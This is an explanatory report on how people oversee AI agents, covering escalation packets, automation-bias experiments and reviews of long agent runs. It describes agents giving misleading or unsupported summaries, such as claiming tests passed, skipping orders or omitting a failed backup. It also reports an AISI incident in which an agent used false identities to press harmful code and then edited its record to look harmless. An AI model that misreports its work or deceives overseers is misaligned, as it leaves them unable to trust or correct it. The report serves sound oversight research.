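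In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier Alibaba system that diagnosed problems and drafted messages for workers to send, change or ignore. On average, it sped up service and raised ratings, and weaker workers benefited most. But the best workers' ratings fell, and more of their customers had to come back. These workers spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly when they used the assistant. Saving workers time within a chat can encourage them to leave it. By contrast, an agent that takes over a whole chat seems to have let workers stay with their other chats.

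Companies can organise supervision in two ways, and the researchers see advantages in both. Specialist supervisors would only watch the agent's chats and step in when needed. They might notice frustration sooner and be readier to act because they would have no customers of their own to serve. Workers in mixed roles, like those in the experiment, would also keep serving their own customers from start to finish. They would stay familiar with customers' problems and could give more attention to difficult ineligible chats, but they might intervene too late.

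Specialists would also deal with angry customers far more often. In the experiment, about one in 12 of the agent's chats became an emotional escalation, compared with about one in 200 of all the chats a mixed-role worker handled or supervised. Earlier intervention might prevent some of these escalations, but the remaining work could be exhausting. Lu worries that constantly dealing with negative emotions would hurt specialists' morale, and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for them, according to the Tuck School of Business. If workers make little effort because they expect to fail, a role made up mostly of failed chats could make the problem worse unless specialists also learn that they can succeed.

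The researchers also worry that specialists would lose skills, but the experiment did not measure this. It had no group of specialist supervisors, it lasted 17 days, and its treated workers still handled nearly all their chats themselves. Its only evidence for mixed roles is the improvement in ineligible chats.

In *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance*, another field experiment on a large e-commerce platform, Lin, Lan and Fu (2025) found that service quality was better when workers relied on AI in an informed way than when they oversaw it reactively, especially for complex questions and before a purchase. A language model judged the quality, so the result does not show whether customers were happier. The study also did not compare specialist supervisors with workers in mixed roles.

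Mixed roles look like the safer choice for Taobao in 2024, because emotional escalations were rare and the experiment found a benefit elsewhere that specialists might not provide. But this depends on the agent taking on few chats. If a better agent took on 80 of every 100 chats instead of 6, a worker in a mixed role would handle only 20 from the start, and these would probably be the unusual ones. The job could gradually become specialist supervision without anyone deciding that it should. To keep workers practised at ordinary chats, the company would then have to give them some that the agent could have handled.

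## Experiments that varied what the reviewer was shown

The Taobao worker would not have had to ask for the order number if the escalation packet had listed it. Whether a packet should also include the agent's own answer is less clear, because the answer can save the reviewer time but can also lead them to repeat the agent's mistake. Several experiments have tested this by giving people similar cases with different information.

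### What current advice puts in the packet

Jarmak (2026), in the technical book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that every escalation state who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why automation cannot decide, and what is on hold until the person answers. AWS has its own list, which also includes the agent's reasoning and data sources, but cites no experiments. Jarmak runs a group of agents on similar principles but has not measured whether the design saves reviewers' attention.

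Some of these items hardly need an experiment, because a reviewer can't act sensibly without knowing that the decision is theirs, what they can choose and what the agent has paused. If the agent keeps working while it waits, for example, it may build on a step that the reviewer then rejects.

Some experimental evidence supports telling reviewers what is at stake. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people checked an AI's output more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

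The remaining items are the evidence, the reasoning, the recommendation and the reason for escalating. All of them can change what the reviewer believes about the case, so they can make the reviewer's decision worse as well as better.

### Telling people that the AI was unsure

Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested two of these items in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind often set off the cameras, so about seven in ten photographs contain no animal. A model sorted most of the photographs and passed the roughly 1% it was least suited to judge to human reviewers.

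The researchers asked 198 people from an online panel to look at 80 of the deferred photographs and decide whether each contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
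| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages in the paper. Following the AI every time would have given 50% accuracy, because the researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult. The effect may be smaller in a real review queue, where reviewers know that every case was deferred. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred all 80 photographs, so the notice made some photographs stand out. The notice also gave no reason for the deferral. Telling reviewers what the agent could not settle might help more, but this experiment did not test that.

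Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points less than people who saw no message. When the AI was right, seeing its prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People seem to have gained less from correct predictions because they would have agreed with most of them anyway. People who saw no message gave the same answer as the AI on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong.

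Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact results would hold for other kinds of data or for experts. They gave the same survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the other effects differed.

### Evidence or a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested many more kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Reviewers checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

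Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then divided new participants into ten groups of about 72 and showed nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output. One group saw search results and quotations copied from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On the 280 hard sentences, this group was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the group without help. No other display produced a significant improvement.

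The other displays failed mainly because their benefits and harms cancelled out. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though they saw a warning that the verdict could be incorrect. People who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79.3%, but did not lose accuracy when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

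Adding a confidence figure did not protect people from wrong verdicts. Verdicts shown with a confidence figure led to significant over-reliance, while verdicts shown alone did not. The evidence that the two displays differ in effect is weak, but it gives no reason to expect a confidence figure to help. Another display, in which two AI outputs argued for opposite verdicts, neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored it.

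The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with one unaided group. Even if no display had any effect, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy among people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people significantly less accurate.

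Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. Jain and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 91.3% for the AI and people with evidence, and 89.3% for the AI and people without it. But the people with evidence took part later, and some may have done the task before. In the final round, the AI and unaided people reached 90.3%.

A clerk who reviews refunds every day is more like the practised participants than the new ones. The clerk may gain little from evidence the agent has selected, at least when that evidence would be easy to find anyway, but could still be misled by the agent's verdict.

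Jarmak makes a related distinction between explaining why an answer might be right and giving the reviewer a practical way to discover that it is wrong. Suppose an agent has changed how a program retries failed requests. It could write a paragraph explaining that the change will not overload the server, or it could supply a test that simulates repeated failures and shows when the retries stop. The test can expose only the kind of mistake it covers, but the paragraph takes time to read and gives the reviewer nothing to check.

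Evidence can mislead too, because the agent usually chooses it. In the fact-checking study, the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no harm. An agent that overlooks the decisive document will leave it out of the packet. A company can reduce this risk by using fixed rules to add certain records to every packet and by giving the reviewer access to everything else.

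### Wrong suggestions shown to radiologists

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs, and experts might be more likely to ignore bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

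| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but even this group chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

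The table compares different mammograms, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI's 30% error rate would be high for a screening tool but not for escalated cases, since the fact-checking AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences it was least sure of. But a reviewer of escalations usually knows that the AI was unsure, and these radiologists had no such warning.

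Experience protected readers much better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated it as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings with or without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experts' resistance to false alarms remains uncertain.

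Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the AI's confidence, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The fact-checking results give little support to showing confidence, and the experiment with radiologists tested none of the three suggestions.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In commit-first review, reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer and can change their judgement afterwards. This lets them use the AI's answer without starting from it. It is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think.

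Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to choose before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people found the ingredient that needed replacing.

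| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all meals, people given cognitive forcing did not do significantly better or worse than people shown the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making reviewers commit to an answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. Some participants in the immediate group also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

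People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also said they were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though this difference could be due to chance. The more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its review screen through a satisfaction survey could therefore choose one that makes reviewers too ready to agree with the AI.

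The benefit also varied between people. Those who enjoy demanding mental work improved at both finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong, while those who enjoy it less improved significantly only at finding the ingredient.

Some medical software already uses the commit-first sequence. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, an AI tool that looks for cancer in images of prostate biopsies. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, the software analyses the image in the background, but the pathologist must examine the whole slide and decide on a diagnosis before activating the AI's output. If the AI has found a suspicious area, it marks the single most suspicious spot. A pathologist who has not diagnosed cancer is prompted to look again, starting there.

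The mark shows the pathologist evidence they can examine but doesn't explain why the spot is suspicious. The procedure can lead a pathologist to change "no cancer" to "cancer", but it doesn't prompt one who has already found cancer to reconsider. This one-sided design makes sense if missing a cancer is much worse than taking a second look.

In the study submitted to the FDA, 16 pathologists examined 527 slides with and without the tool. With the tool, their detection rate on slides containing cancer was 7.3 percentage points higher, and their results on benign slides did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the tool helps, but not that it helps because pathologists see the AI's output later, since the study did not test showing it from the start.

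People can still defer to an AI after recording their own answer first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists to reassess their first reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording both answers at least lets a company see how often its reviewers switch and whether the new answers are better.

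Jarmak suggests an alternative for code review that doesn't hide the agent's work. The screen would ask the reviewer which access rule had changed and which test showed that it still kept unauthorized people out. These questions are harder to answer without looking at the change than "Have you reviewed this?", although tired reviewers may learn to type something meaningless. Jarmak would reserve them for consequential decisions that people are likely to approve without checking, because asking them every time would exhaust reviewers' patience.

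### When a recommendation is worth showing

Recommendations improve people's answers when the AI is right, and a reviewer who agrees with one can finish quickly. Whether they improve overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right about the cases that reach the reviewer.

Let a be the AI's chance of being right about an escalated case. Let g be the accuracy that reviewers gain from seeing its recommendation when it is right, and l the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. Showing the recommendation helps when

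a × g > (1 − a) × l

which simplifies to

a > l / (g + l)

In the wildlife experiment, seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Showing the predictions would therefore have helped overall only if the AI had been right more than 63% of the time. It was right on 50% of the photographs in the experiment and on 57.7% of all those it deferred, so people did better without seeing its prediction.

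For the meals, the averages imply that an immediate suggestion added about 32 points when it was right and subtracted 41 when it was wrong, so it would help on balance only if the AI was right more than 56% of the time. With cognitive forcing, the figures were about 27 and 22, and the threshold was 45%. These are rough estimates for one task, but they suggest that forcing could matter most when the AI is right about half the time, because an immediate suggestion then does harm and a delayed one may still help.

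The trigger therefore affects what the packet should contain. An agent that escalates its least confident cases may be right about only 60% of them, so showing its recommendation immediately is risky. If a shop escalates every refund above $200, its agent might be right about 95% of the escalated cases, because many of them will be easy. Showing clerks the recommendation would then stop them from overturning many correct decisions.

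But a clerk who approved every recommendation would also be right 95% of the time. Review is useful only if the clerk catches some of the other 5% without rejecting too many good decisions. Overall accuracy can be high even when reviewers add nothing, so a shop should count both the agent's mistakes that reviewers correct and the correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

The cost rule for escalating also applies to the reviewer's time. If studying the evidence before seeing a recommendation costs an extra $1 of the clerk's time and a mistake costs $20, the clerk's accuracy has to rise by more than 5 percentage points to justify the extra time. The 4 points that the new fact-checkers gained from evidence would not be enough. If a mistake costs $400, accuracy only has to rise by just over a quarter of a point.

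### One refund in two versions

Suppose the customer with the broken $400 coffee machine has sent a photograph of a cracked water tank. The serial number visible in the photograph does not match the machine the shop sent. The agent has noted the damage and the date of the claim but has given the serial number too little weight, and it recommends a refund with 64% confidence. The shop could present the case to a clerk in either of these ways:

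| | Verdict first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the screen | "Recommended: refund $400. Confidence: 64%." | "Does this photograph show the machine we sent?" |
| Next | "The damage is visible and the claim is within 30 days." | The photograph, both serial numbers, the returns policy and the customer's earlier claims |
| Evidence | Behind a link | Already on the screen |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Refund, ask for the machine back, refuse, or request more information |
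| Recommendation | Already visible | Appears after the clerk answers |

Both versions would also state that the payment is on hold and that this clerk is responsible for the decision. The verdict-first layout is common. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants were instructed to read the AI's verdict, certainty and explanation, and could then click to see the evidence.

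Judging by the wildlife and mammogram experiments, many clerks, especially new ones, would approve the refund in the verdict-first version. The fact-checking experiment suggests that seeing the 64% would not make them much more careful. In the evidence-first version, a new clerk should be more likely to notice the serial numbers. An experienced clerk might have checked them anyway and so would gain less from the layout, but would also avoid starting from a wrong answer. The meal experiment suggests that some clerks would abandon a correct judgement once the recommendation appeared, and that some would find the procedure tiresome.

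Now suppose the agent is right because the warehouse recorded the wrong serial number. Most clerks who see the verdict first would quickly approve the refund, but more of those who see the evidence first might refuse it or make an honest customer send back a broken machine. When the AI was right, the fact-checkers were right 86% of the time with its full output and 79.3% of the time with the evidence alone. Showing clerks the recommendation after their first answer could recover some of that lost accuracy.

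For this refund, the evidence-first version seems better because the agent is unsure, a mistake would cost far more than a minute of the clerk's time, and the clerk can check the decisive fact at a glance. For a $15 refund, the shop might reasonably show the recommendation first, or not ask a clerk at all.

These predictions extend findings about single images and sentences to an agent's actions. Jarmak warns that nearly all the oversight research cited in the book predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about suggestions also apply to actions. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people did approve an agent's actions, but the experiment measured how often they caught a bad command and didn't test whether a different layout would have helped.

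Commit-first review is hard to apply to permission prompts, because the proposed action is itself the recommendation. A programmer who reads "Delete these four branches?" has already seen the agent's recommendation. To get an independent judgement, the agent would have to ask something like "Which of these branches are still in use?" before proposing the deletion, then compare the answer with its plan. Waymo's car asked a similar question about the school bus and still got a wrong answer, so the agent should also check the reply against any evidence it has before deleting anything.

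## People supervising long agent runs in software and science

An agent can ask a programmer which branches are still in use, but a programmer who has left it working for hours may not know. They know the goal well and remember how things were at the start, but that memory can mislead them if things have changed.

### A question about deleting a table

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent at 10 a.m. to move the shop's orders into a redesigned database. They agree to back up the old table of orders, copy the orders into a new table, switch the checkout to the new table and then delete the old one. The developer turns to other work. At 4 p.m. the agent reports that it has copied all valid orders, that the tests pass and that nothing uses the old table. It asks for permission to delete the table.

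To answer, the developer needs to know whether the new table holds everything, whether any program still reads the old one, and whether they could get the old one back. The summary seems to settle the first two points, but the log of the agent's actions gives a different picture:

| The agent's summary | The log |
|---|---|
| It copied all valid orders | At 11:40 the copy failed on 2,100 orders with no postcode, and the agent changed the script to skip them |
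| The tests pass | The tests cover the checkout, and none of them counts the orders |
| Nothing uses the old table | The agent searched only the checkout's code, but the accountants' monthly report also reads the table |
| No mention of a backup | The backup failed when the disk filled up, and the agent did not try again |

The first two statements are accurate if read narrowly, and the third is a guess based on an incomplete search. The missing backup is the most dangerous part, because the developer remembers that the plan began with a backup and will probably assume it was made.

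The developer can learn about those six hours by following the work as it happens (kept context), by working out what happened afterwards from the log, the files and the database (rebuilt context), or by reading the agent's summary (received context). A developer who looked in at 11:40 would know about the skipped orders. One who searched the log at 4 p.m. could find them, given enough time, but one with only the summary would have to wonder what "valid" meant. A good packet for a refund can fit on one screen, but the evidence for this decision is scattered over six hours of earlier decisions.

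### Few developers watch the agent work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing its code afterwards. They rarely monitored the agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

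The researchers suspect that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were fairly easy to check. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what the same people would do during a six-hour run. One developer described longer sessions in which, after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Agents have improved a lot since then, which makes it more tempting to leave them unsupervised.

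Watching agents work also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Many of these agents show their written plan beside a live view of the browser, so people had to divide their attention between the two. Supervising narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. It also increased their mental load and made them feel less in control.

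Without saved context, the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study relied on substitutes such as the agent's plan. Several judged the agent's work by whether its plan looked good, assuming the agent had followed it. This is understandable, since they had often helped write the plan and it was much shorter than the code. But agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed recorded sessions with coding agents and found that the agents never carried out, on average, about 28% of the steps they had planned.

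People also used test results as a stand-in. These are better evidence than a plan because they depend on the code the agent wrote, but they can miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. People readily found the fault when it made the checks fail, but when the checks passed they often missed it and were still confident in the code.

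The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also described a growing distance from their own projects. One called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level" and had spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Others felt they had to review all the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". But another developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved.

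This distance makes it harder to answer questions later. A developer who wrote the copying script would remember that some orders had no postcode, but one who only approved the plan would not, and may not know which part of the log to open.

### Right numbers from the wrong method

Scientists who delegate work to agents also have to judge how the agents reached their results. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do ordinary laboratory tasks. Its team runs the agents on set tasks without watching them, then examines the results and logs. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

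Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know the agent's limits and can see what it is doing and control it. They think companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval requests but neglect the knowledge people need to use them. They examine three kinds of oversight: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering, which means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts.

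They argue for auditing with an example in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent produced a neat file, and its numbers fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer. The team discovered the error only when it reviewed the procedure. The agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

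The team knew the right answer in advance but still missed the fault when they checked the result against it. Most people who delegate work to an agent have no right answer to compare with. But reading time limits auditing too. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

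For monitoring, Ryo showed the researchers a simple graph of the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh conclude that people need a few signals closely tied to the purpose of the work rather than a display of everything the agent does. This is sensible, but Ryo was not supervising an agent live, so the case does not show that anyone would catch an error in time. The graph can also miss errors. One programming language the agent used counts from zero and another from one. If the agent did not account for the difference, every label would be attached to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

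The steering case was a disagreement about how much to put in the prompt. With sparse instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself and could choose badly. With full instructions, the scientists did much of the thinking in advance, which defeated part of the purpose of delegating, and the test might show only that the agent could follow instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run.

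These few cases from one laboratory can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The fly case does show that an unacceptable method can produce a correct-looking result. In the shop, a test that compared average order values in the two tables could likewise pass even with 2,100 orders missing.

### What people gain from reading the trace

A person who returns to a run can work out what the agent did from a trace, which shows the agent's steps, often with screenshots and short explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

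In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed it only three times. Many participants found the traces long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point or failing to check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back".

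The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements shown alongside the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different questions. Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as the developers trusted a good plan. This may be why the flowchart did badly.

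For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to jump to the relevant text and screenshot. They imagined that they had started the tasks and were returning to check the answers, half of which were wrong. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
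|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. The small rise in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. Participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, and they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

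The time savings and the overall rise in confidence could both be due to chance. The clearest change was that participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, but even that evidence is borderline in such a small study.

The researchers suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to this false confidence. They made the checklists by hand, following the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A real system might do the same in the shop, putting a tick beside "copy all valid orders" and linking to the line where the agent reported having done so.

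The experiment may also understate how hard it is to come back to a long run. Participants had five minutes for a self-contained question. Many used the browser to redo the task themselves, but the developer in the shop can't redo six hours of work before answering.

### Why an agent's account is weak evidence

The software that runs an agent records each command automatically, but the model that made the decisions also writes the summary. If the model wrongly treated orders without postcodes as invalid at 11:40, it will probably make the same mistake when it describes the work at 4 p.m., so the summary can't act as a second opinion. The summary may also be incomplete because a model can lose track of decisions it made hours earlier, as one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained.

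Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with their logs in about 5,100 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. On average, the messages referred to only 9% of the actions. The messages were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code as in other sessions, so an incomplete message was not a useful warning sign.

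Some of the agents' claims had no supporting actions in their logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only file reading and text searches. Another reported sending its changes to the shared server when it had not. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found supporting actions for only 36. All 99 were claims that simple rules had failed to match to the log, so the share of supported claims overall could be quite different.

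Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the work it had done. Such a summary would especially mislead someone who remembers little besides the plan. However, part of this pattern results from how it was measured. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no summary can match the plan better than it matches the log. The finding is still plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

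In rare cases an agent may mislead people. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cyber-security test in July 2026 in which an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for approval. A human maintainer of the project refused the change. When somebody challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. It found no harm from the incident and cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside testing. Its own security monitoring uncovered the incident, but it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

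### Checking a summary against the log

One objection is that people have to rely on summaries because reading the full logs takes too long. The 100 real coding sessions that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) assembled for *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* average about 54,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), which is roughly 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading. A developer who needed three hours to answer one question would lose much of the benefit of delegating. Dhanorkar and colleagues accordingly regard shortcuts such as skimming as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

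A summary that listed all 59 actions in a typical session would be useless, since many of them only open a file. But the reader can't tell from a summary which omissions matter. The developer can check a few claims on which the decision depends, instead of reading the whole log or simply trusting the summary.

The developer needs a log that the agent cannot edit, with each claim linked to the entry that supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that claims about results need a different link from claims about actions. "I changed the script" can link to the edit, but "the tests pass" should link to the test run, and the display should mark the claim if the tests were not run. People caught no more errors with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' heavily linked display, so links alone may not help much. The links should lead to the output of the test or query, not to another sentence the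 agent wrote.

Omissions are harder to check because there is no claim to start from. A person, or possibly another model, could search the log for decisions the user would have wanted to know about. In each of Sun and colleagues' 100 sessions, the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The researchers gave eight models only the record before the objection and asked them to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. In one of the paper's examples, a clean-up might delete saved data the user wanted to keep, much like the old orders table.

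Depending on the model, the citations included at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. When Sun and colleagues grouped the record by task, putting each request together with the agent's actions and its reply, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Newer, stronger models may do better, but a search that misses about half of the important decisions can't establish that there are none.

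A model can also accept too many claims when it checks them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the 99 claims they had checked by hand. It accepted 37 claims that they had rejected, and rejected only seven that they had accepted. If a software team used such a model to check its agent's summaries, many unsupported claims would reach the developer with the checking model's approval.

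Some of the most useful checks on the orders table can be run without a model or the log. A fixed query can count the orders in both tables, and the database can list every program that has read the old table in the past two months. The backup system can show the date of the last backup that somebody successfully restored. These results describe the database as it is at 4 p.m., so they don't depend on the agent's account or the developer's memory. The shop could require these results with every request to delete a table.

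The developer could also refuse the deletion and have the agent rename the old table. Renaming takes no extra disk space, and the 2,100 missing orders would still be in the renamed table. The accountants' report would fail the next time it ran, but somebody could fix it within minutes by restoring the old name. If the shop kept the renamed table for two months, the developer could answer at 4 p.m. without first reconstructing everything the agent had done since 10.

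## Airline pilots and the autopilot

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly the aircraft while they work out what has gone wrong, whereas a developer who is unsure about deleting a table can rename it and wait. Aviation has studied this kind of hand-over for longer than any other field, and flight recorders and simulators show in unusual detail how it can fail. Pilots may get poor information from the machine or lack the skill to take over. Both happened in the loss of Air France flight 447.

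### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, recovered the recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash and reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, as is normal on flights that long. Two co-pilots stayed at the controls. The pilot flying, who only had to supervise the autopilot at that point, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. His colleague, whose job was to monitor the flight and deal with faults, had 4,479.

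At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds began to differ, and the autopilot disconnected, followed a few seconds later by the automatic control of engine thrust. The aircraft also lost a protection that normally prevents a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

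| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took the controls and soon raised the nose |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 18 seconds | The aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left became correct again |
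| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
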